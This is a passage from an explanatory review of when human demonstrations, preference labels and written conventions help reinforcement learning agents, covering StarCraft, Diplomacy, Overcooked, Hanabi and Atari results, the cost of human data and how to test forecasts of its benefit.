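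StarCraft II is also a two-player zero-sum game in its standard competitive form, but human data helped enormously there. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called AlphaStar, starting with imitation of 971,000 recorded human games. The full system reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. In a smaller test on one map, the researchers compared different uses of human data:

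| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent rated 418, so the agent without human data had barely learned to play.

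The zero-sum guarantee applies only once an agent has found an equilibrium, and equilibria are very hard to find in StarCraft. In an example from Vinyals and colleagues, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units loses more often if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of precise steps that would show their worth. The penalty and the extra rewards keep the agent trying such strategies throughout training. This may explain why reinforcement learning raised the imitation agent's rating by 604 points with the penalty and extra rewards, but by only 84 without them.

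The researchers also wanted AlphaStar to cope with likely human strategies, but this test used other agents as opponents, so it can't measure that benefit. The test also doesn't show that complex games always need human data. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI Five beat professionals at Dota 2, another complex video game, after training on hand-designed rewards. OpenAI Five played with simplified rules and a restricted choice of characters.

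### One board game with two or seven players

Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison because the same rules work with two players or seven. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at once. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's plans from their moves.

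In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. In the two-player version, it averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. A turn in Diplomacy often offers more than 10^20 possible actions, so having that many choices did not by itself make human data necessary.

The seven-player version is still zero-sum overall, but players need temporary allies, and the two-player guarantee no longer applies. Equal players would average 14.3%. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another:

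| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA did badly even among DORA agents from another training run. This suggests that the agents in each run developed their own way of cooperating, like the drivers who learned different sides of the road.

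A successor called Diplodocus stayed closer to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first cloned human games, then penalised departures from the clone during self-play. Once the planning calculation settles, the probability of each action is roughly proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

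Here τ(a) is the clone's probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is the expected score, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. If both have the same expected score, the agent chooses them in the same proportions as people do. If B's expected score is 0.1 higher, the agent chooses B 23% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. The agent therefore departs from human habits more often when doing so raises its score more or when the penalty is weaker. During training, the simulated players use a range of values for λ, while the agent usually uses a small one, so it learns to respond to human-like players without copying their errors.

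The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one anonymous agent, and each of four agents played 50 games.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for moving away from human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% |
| BRBot | Training against cloned humans | 23% |
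| DORA | None | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the results don't separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA still scored close to an equal share, so self-play alone produced a roughly average player, although it had mastered the two-player version of the game.

Starting from human data wasn't enough to match agents that were also kept near human play during training. In a separate test against a mixed population of agents, self-play that started from a human clone without a strong constraint to stay near it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. AlphaStar also started from human play and improved further when it was kept near it, though exploration was a major reason there.

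### Cooking with a partner

Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate that play, and then trained an agent to work with the model. They used the human data to model the agent's partner, while the agent learned its own actions from the reward.

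Sixty people then played with this agent, a self-play agent, or one trained with a population of other agents. The agent trained with the human clone scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom pot. In another, it would only walk one way around a ring and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

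Human data helped less in the two kitchens that needed the most planning between players. The models cloned from human play were weakest there, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this as the reason for the smaller gain. They also consider another explanation, that a clumsy, unpredictable partner prepares an agent for more situations whether or not it resembles a person. They think this is unlikely, but guess that self-play over many kitchens might recover much of the lost performance.

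### Learning to coordinate without human data

Later work supports part of that rival explanation. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied population of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. The resulting Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher with people than either a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human clone, and people preferred it as a partner. Training with a human clone had beaten plain self-play in Overcooked, but it did worse than a better training method that used no human data.

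*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) also supports Carroll and colleagues' guess about varied kitchens. Its agents trained by self-play across many environments, then cooperated with people and unfamiliar agents in new environments.

The road example shows why training with varied partners can work. Suppose two drivers meet ten times and see each other's choice after each meeting. An agent that has practised with both left-keeping and right-keeping partners can guess the first time and copy its partner from then on. It scores 9.5 on average, half a point less than an agent that has seen a demonstration. If the first mismatch is a crash that ends the episode, the same agent averages 5, and a demonstration adds five points. Overcooked is closer to the first case, because a cook has many chances to notice what its partner is doing and most mistakes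 waste only a little time.

Another approach makes the agent indifferent to arbitrary conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods, including Other-Play, which uses the symmetries of a game. On the road, it would randomly swap "left" and "right" for each driver during training, so neither label could become a convention. Suppose the drivers could also score 0.8 by both stopping. Because of the random swaps, choosing a side would score only 0.5 on average, so agents trained this way would stop. They would coordinate well with each other but score nothing with people who keep left. Such methods can use a game's rules to find a choice that stands out, but not to discover an arbitrary choice that people have already made.

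An agent trained with varied partners can also miss what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this and added onions, producing worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had learned to maximise the environment's own reward, so none had shown it this kind of preference. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained agents on deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, its method was the only one to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, although the evidence was modest (p = 0.045).

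Three recent papers try to improve on training with varied partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that varied partners often aren't enough, and report strong results with people after blocking off parts of the environment during training. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested 30 people in kitchens with two humans and one machine. Their method, which steers the team towards better habits, outperformed the alternatives. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and Liang (2026) combine varied partners with varied environments and report the best results among the methods they compared.

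### Conventions that people have written down

Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games with unknown partners. The models could test each program only with a copy of itself, for up to two hours. In one layout of a newer version of Overcooked, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with partners from other training runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. But the models were trained on a great deal of human text, so their success doesn't clearly show that agents can coordinate without human data.

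The researchers also tested Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Experienced players agree beforehand on what hints mean. The table shows average two-player scores, out of 25, with three kinds of partner. The third partner is a bot that follows one written set of human conventions.

| Agent | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
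|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, which limits how agents interpret past moves | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without written conventions | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with written conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play that also imitates Fable's program | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Reading the conventions raised Fable's score with the convention bot by about five points, to close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. It slightly lowered Fable's score with the bots trained on human games, so knowing a convention helps only with partners who use it. The written conventions served the same purpose as the single demonstration in the road example, although they are neither demonstrations nor preference labels. The models had already learned much of this material in earlier training, which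 may have reduced the measured gain. All of these partners were bots, and live players might adapt better or be less consistent.

### Finding the dependence before training

A forecaster can check whether the return depends on conventions that only human data reveals, starting with the task's rules. Human data is likely to help, however easy exploration is, if the agent must coordinate with people, several ways of coordinating earn the same reward, and a first mistake greatly reduces the return. In a two-player zero-sum game, conventions give little reason to collect human data, although difficulty with exploration still might.

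In a pilot on a small version of the task, the forecaster can train several agents by self-play from different random starts, then pair them with each other. A large fall in score, as with DORA or the simulated drivers, shows that incompatible conventions exist. A small fall is less informative. In Hanabi, agents trained by self-play with extra randomness scored 24.4 when paired across separate runs but only 4.4 with the convention bot, because all the runs had learned a different convention from the one the bot used.

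The forecaster can therefore also record a few games between people, train a clone to imitate the players, and pair the pilot agents with it. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents did much worse with such a clone than with copies of themselves, and they also had trouble with real people. The effect was smaller in the human study, perhaps because people learn to work around an agent's habits and a clone does not, so this check may overstate the gain from human data.

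## How well would a simple rule have predicted the results?

When an agent will act alone, there are no partners to coordinate with, and a forecaster can start with a simpler comparison. If a person plays a game far better than the agent does, the agent probably has something to learn from that person. This suggests a rule:

expect a gain if the demonstrator outscores the agent trained without demonstrations

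The published Atari results include both scores, so anyone can check the rule against them. The counts below are new calculations from the tables of two studies that did not test the rule.

### Seven right out of nine

Ibarz and colleagues list their expert's average score on each of nine games. For six of the games, they also give the scores of agents that learned from 6,800 preference labels without demonstrations. On the other three, such agents did far worse than the expert.

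| Game | Demonstrator's average | Agent without demonstrations | Rule predicts | Observed effect of demonstrations | Rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | Gain | Gain | Yes |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | Gain | Gain | Yes |
| Hero | 71,023 | Far lower | Gain | Gain | Yes |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | Gain | Gain | Yes |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | Gain | Not significant | No |
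| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | Gain | None, possibly harm | No |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | No gain | Not significant | Yes |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | No gain | Not significant | Yes |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | No gain | Harm | Yes |

The rule is right on seven games. Always answering "no gain" would have been right on five.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to come up for air. None of the agents learned to resurface, with or without demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues trace this to their own training set-up, which hid the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent could make up for the penalty by staying down and shooting more enemies. The labels also didn't show the size of rewards, which contributed to the failure. The expert's recordings contained the right behaviour, but the learned reward did not favour it, and comparing scores can't reveal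 this problem.

Beam Rider is closer to a tie. Agents without demonstrations reached 4,000 using half the labels, almost the same score as agents with demonstrations and the full set of labels.

Seven correct predictions out of nine is weak evidence, because guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 9% of the time. The researchers picked Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero for their exploration difficulty, so the rule was almost certain to get those three right. On the other six games, the rule is right four times, while always predicting "no gain" is right five times. The baseline also used a learned reward instead of the native one. Anyone writing such a rule today already knows the results, which makes it easy to pick one that fits.

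### Forty-two games with the native reward

Hester and colleagues trained their agents on each game's own score, which allows a larger and more relevant test. Their table gives the expert's best and worst scores on each game instead of an average, so there are several ways to apply the rule. The rule has to predict the long-run result, in which demonstrations were ahead on 20 of the 42 games.

| Forecast | Games with a predicted gain | Correct, out of 42 |
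|---|---|---|
| Always "gain" | 42 | 20 |
| Always "no gain" | 0 | 22 |
| Gain if the expert's best score beats the reward-only agent | 30 | 20 |
| Gain if the midpoint of the expert's best and worst scores does | 25 | 21 |
| Gain if the expert's worst score does | 13 | 25 |
| Gain if a clone of the expert does | 4 | 26 |

The rule does no better than a coin flip when it uses the midpoint. Using the worst score improves it a little, to 25 correct forecasts, but that is only three more than always predicting "no gain" would get. On 17 of the games, the prediction depends on whether the forecaster uses the best or the worst demonstration, so a forecast based on a single recording could easily be wrong. Using the clone produced no false predictions of a gain, but it missed 16 of the 20 gains.

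The original nine games now look like a lucky sample. With the native reward, the midpoint rule is again right on seven of them, this time missing Beam Rider and Breakout, but it is right on only 14 of the other 33 games. Near-ties do not explain the poor result either. When the eleven games on which the two agents finished within 5% of each other are removed from all 42, the rule is right on 16 of the remaining 31.

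The rule fails in both directions. In Asteroids, the expert's worst game scored 14,170, but the agent trained with demonstrations scored only 3,796, slightly below the reward-only agent's 3,918. Hester and colleagues note that people may play very differently from an agent, or use information that it lacks. On most games, their imitation networks could not perfectly reproduce the expert's choices, even on the recordings they had trained on.

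In Atlantis, the expert's best game scored 22,400, far below the reward-only agent's 303,375, yet the agent with demonstrations reached 920,214. A weak demonstrator can apparently still give an agent a useful start, although the agent with demonstrations was also the only one with a penalty on large network weights, which may have helped.

A very large expert lead over the reward-only score is more informative. On Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the midpoint of the expert's scores was more than ten times the reward-only score, and demonstrations helped on all five. But the threshold of ten was chosen after seeing the results, and most forecasters would have predicted the benefit on the first three games without it.

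The table doesn't include scores at one million steps, so it can't be used to test the rule that early in training. But demonstrations were ahead on all but one game at that point, so knowing the training budget would have helped a forecaster more than knowing the demonstrator's score.

### A forecast without the full run

The rule has a more basic flaw, which is that it needs the final score from a full reward-only run. A usable version could replace that score with cheaper measurements:

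1. Fix the algorithm, the budget and the smallest gain that would matter.
2. Train on reward alone for a small part of the budget, perhaps 2%, from several random starts. Record how often the agent earns a reward and whether its score is rising.
3. Record five to ten demonstrations and score them.
4. Train a clone on most of the demonstrations. Measure its score, and how well it predicts the demonstrator's actions in the rest.

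A large gain is likely if the pilot agent hardly ever earns a reward, the demonstrations score well, and the clone earns a reward at least occasionally. If the pilot agent's score is already climbing steadily towards the demonstrator's, the gain is likely to be small or zero. These criteria follow from how demonstrations help, but no one has established the exact thresholds, so a forecaster would have to set them from earlier, similar tasks.

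The pilot run can miss learning that starts late. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports a related problem with using a language model to improve a reward function based on short training runs. On a puzzle called KeyCorridor, agents ended with 49% success when those runs lasted 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. Each length was repeated only three times, but the shorter runs were clearly unreliable.

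Zhou, Ling and colleagues (*Beyond Solvability*, 2026) had more success with a short training run. They trained a language model on a small random sample from 2,048 maths problems and used it to estimate how a full run would do on each problem. The estimates had a rank correlation with the real rewards of 0.94 early in training and 0.88 late in training. But these correlations are for the level of reward, and a forecaster needs to predict the difference between two training methods.

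Improvement is harder to predict than final accuracy. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested how well one can predict which rarely solved maths problems will improve in each of 18 training runs that started from two small language models. Measurements available before training, such as the starting success rate and a larger model's success rate, captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy for the two models, but only 30% and 24% for improvement. The results of one existing run predicted a new run better than all these measurements combined. A forecaster should therefore look for earlier training runs on the same model before designing a pilot. For a model without any, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, as a sign of whether reward training will work. Neither study measured gains from demonstrations.

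Demonstration scores measure how well a person does the task, but not whether the agent can learn from that person, as Asteroids showed. The scores can also vary widely, as in Pitfall, where the expert's five games ranged from 3,662 to 47,821.

Demonstrations can be useful even when a policy cloned from them scores poorly. In *OneDemo* (2026), a policy based on one demonstration of a simulated basketball task succeeded 3.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 98.0% afterwards. With another demonstration of the same task, the success rate went from 97.6% to 98.8%. The weaker starting policy's occasional successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

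A high score can also be misleading. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares five checkpoints from a language model's supervised training. Checkpoints with higher success rates before reinforcement learning tended to do worse afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.75. More varied answers were associated with better results, with a correlation of +0.69, so a forecaster should check whether the clone still tries different things.

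Adding demonstrations to the pilot would test their effect directly, but might exaggerate it. In *ReSkill* (2026), an AI agent that writes programs to control a robot reached its first success sooner when it had one demonstration to read. After further revision, though, its best programs were about equally reliable with or without the demonstration. They built a tower in 7 of 8 trials with it and 6 of 8 without, and stacked blocks in 7 of 8 with it and 8 of 8 without.

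### When are the human hours worth paying for?

Even a correct forecast of a gain doesn't settle whether to collect the data. If human data lets an agent reach the same score in fewer steps, it pays for itself when

w × h < c × N

where w is the price of an hour of human work, h is the number of hours, c is the price of one environment step and N is the number of steps saved. The price of a step should include computing, wear on the equipment and the time of anyone who resets the scene.

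The human time required is easy to estimate for Atari. The recordings of Montezuma's Revenge that Ibarz and colleagues used contain 17,949 steps, or about 20 minutes of play at 15 steps a second. Their nine hours of labelling come to 4.8 seconds per label, within the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues measured.

Christiano and colleagues also published prices for computing and labelling. In 2017, a suitable machine cost about $700 a month, so a day of training cost about $25. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. The next table uses these prices and assumes a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second. It also includes a physical robot that takes 15 steps a second and costs an assumed $10 an hour.

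| Human data | Human time | Cost | Steps it must save in the simulator | Steps it must save on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | $2.40 | 9 million | 13,000 |
| 6,800 preference labels | 9 hours | $66 | 250 million | 350,000 |

To cover their cost, the labels would have to save five times as many simulator steps as Ibarz and colleagues' agents took in total, but only about seven hours of movement on the robot. Skilled operators earn more than the minimum wage, and computing prices have changed since 2017, so the difference between the simulator and the robot matters more than the exact amounts.

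The same reduction in training time can justify demonstrations on a robot but not in a simulator. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' work, 25 demonstrations of carrying a ball reduced the movement a simulated hand needed for training by 92 hours. If recording them took an hour and cost $7, they would save $920 on a physical hand at $10 an hour. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time would complete those 92 hours of movement in under an hour for about $1, so the demonstrations would cost more than they saved.

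Demonstrations can also reduce other human work. In Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations were more useful than 6,800 without them. The demonstrations took 84 minutes to record and saved about seven and a half hours of labelling.

Because the forecast may be wrong, the expected saving is the chance of a gain multiplied by c × N. With a 25% chance, the steps saved would have to be worth four times the cost of the human data to break even. The pilot also costs money, so when demonstrations take 20 minutes and cost $2.40, it is cheaper to record them and see whether they help than to forecast. Forecasting is more useful when the data would require, for example, a month of robot operation or thousands of expert-written solutions.

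The inequality doesn't apply if reward-only training would never reach the required score, because no number of extra steps could replace the demonstrations. In that case, the human data is worth buying if a working agent is worth its price.

### How to test the forecasts

A proper test would use tasks on which no forecaster has seen results. The organisers would draw these tasks at random from a larger collection, because picking the hard ones makes gains easy to predict. Each forecaster would see only the pilot measurements, then record the probability of a gain and its expected size before the full runs begin.

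The organisers would also have to try as many settings for the agent without demonstrations as for the one with them, and give both the same extras, such as a penalty on large weights. They should repeat the comparison with several algorithms, including one with a novelty bonus, because the rule's prediction can change with the algorithm. On Enduro and Breakout, A3C agents trained on scripted labels scored below the expert's average, so the rule would have predicted gains for A3C, although it predicted none for DQN.

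Counting correct answers is a crude way to score the forecasts, because it treats a cautious mistake like a confident one. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) lists 28 predictions fixed before the results, of which 19 came true, but warns that this is not a success rate because some predictions were stricter than others. The *Brier score* avoids part of this problem:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

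Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a gain and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a gain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, so a useful method must average less. It should also beat a forecaster who knows only how often demonstrations helped on earlier tasks at the same budget. To judge predictions of the gain's size, the organisers could compare their average error with that of always predicting zero.

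If a method is right 65% of the time, the test would need about 85 tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from coin tossing, so the 42 Atari games would be too few.

Repeated runs also matter, because nobody can predict a difference that changes from one run to the next. Duan's study estimates R, the reliability of the average over all runs, from how well the average results of one half of the runs agree with those of the other half. No forecast made before training can be expected to correlate with the overall average by more than √R, which Duan calls the *noise ceiling*. If the ceiling were 0.6, a forecast with a correlation of 0.52 would be close to the best possible. Duan's ceilings were about 0.9, so most of the missing accuracy there was due to the predictors rather than to variation between runs.

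No published study appears to have tested forecasts of the gain from demonstrations across a range of unseen tasks. In the closest study, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a small language model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs and used a program to grade its answers. In the pilot, 15 steps of reward-only training barely raised the score on hard problems, from 0.311 to 0.314. Training on 1,200 worked answers raised it to 0.785.

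Sagtani and Garg then fixed their hypotheses and analysis in writing before the full run. Reward-only training reached 0.325 after 60 steps, worked answers alone reached 0.828, and worked answers followed by reward training reached 0.830. This matched what the pilot had suggested, and the computing for the whole study cost only $8.69. But all the problems came from one subject, a program had generated the worked answers, and the reward training was short, so this one correct prediction can't show which tasks benefit from worked answers.

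*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports robotics forecasts that were recorded in advance. A formula for predicting how often imitation policies would succeed was off by an average of 29 percentage points on 20 new configurations of simple tasks. A later forecast, for human-like demonstrations, was off by an average of 10.7 points, compared with 17.0 for a naive forecast. That 6.3-point improvement fell short of the 10 points the researchers had required beforehand. These forecasts covered only imitation, with no reward-only agent for comparison.

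Language models could also forecast the results. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models predicted the effects of 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results and underestimated large effects, typically giving about 1.2 units of change when the real change was 2. Its accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Some of the changes were meant to lower the score and others to raise it, which probably made the direction easier to predict than it would be for demonstrations.

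Models may be less reliable at predicting the results of their own work. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents predicted a range for the score of each program they wrote before testing it. The real score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and most of the misses were below it. The agents did not become more accurate over time, even with a record of their past predictions.
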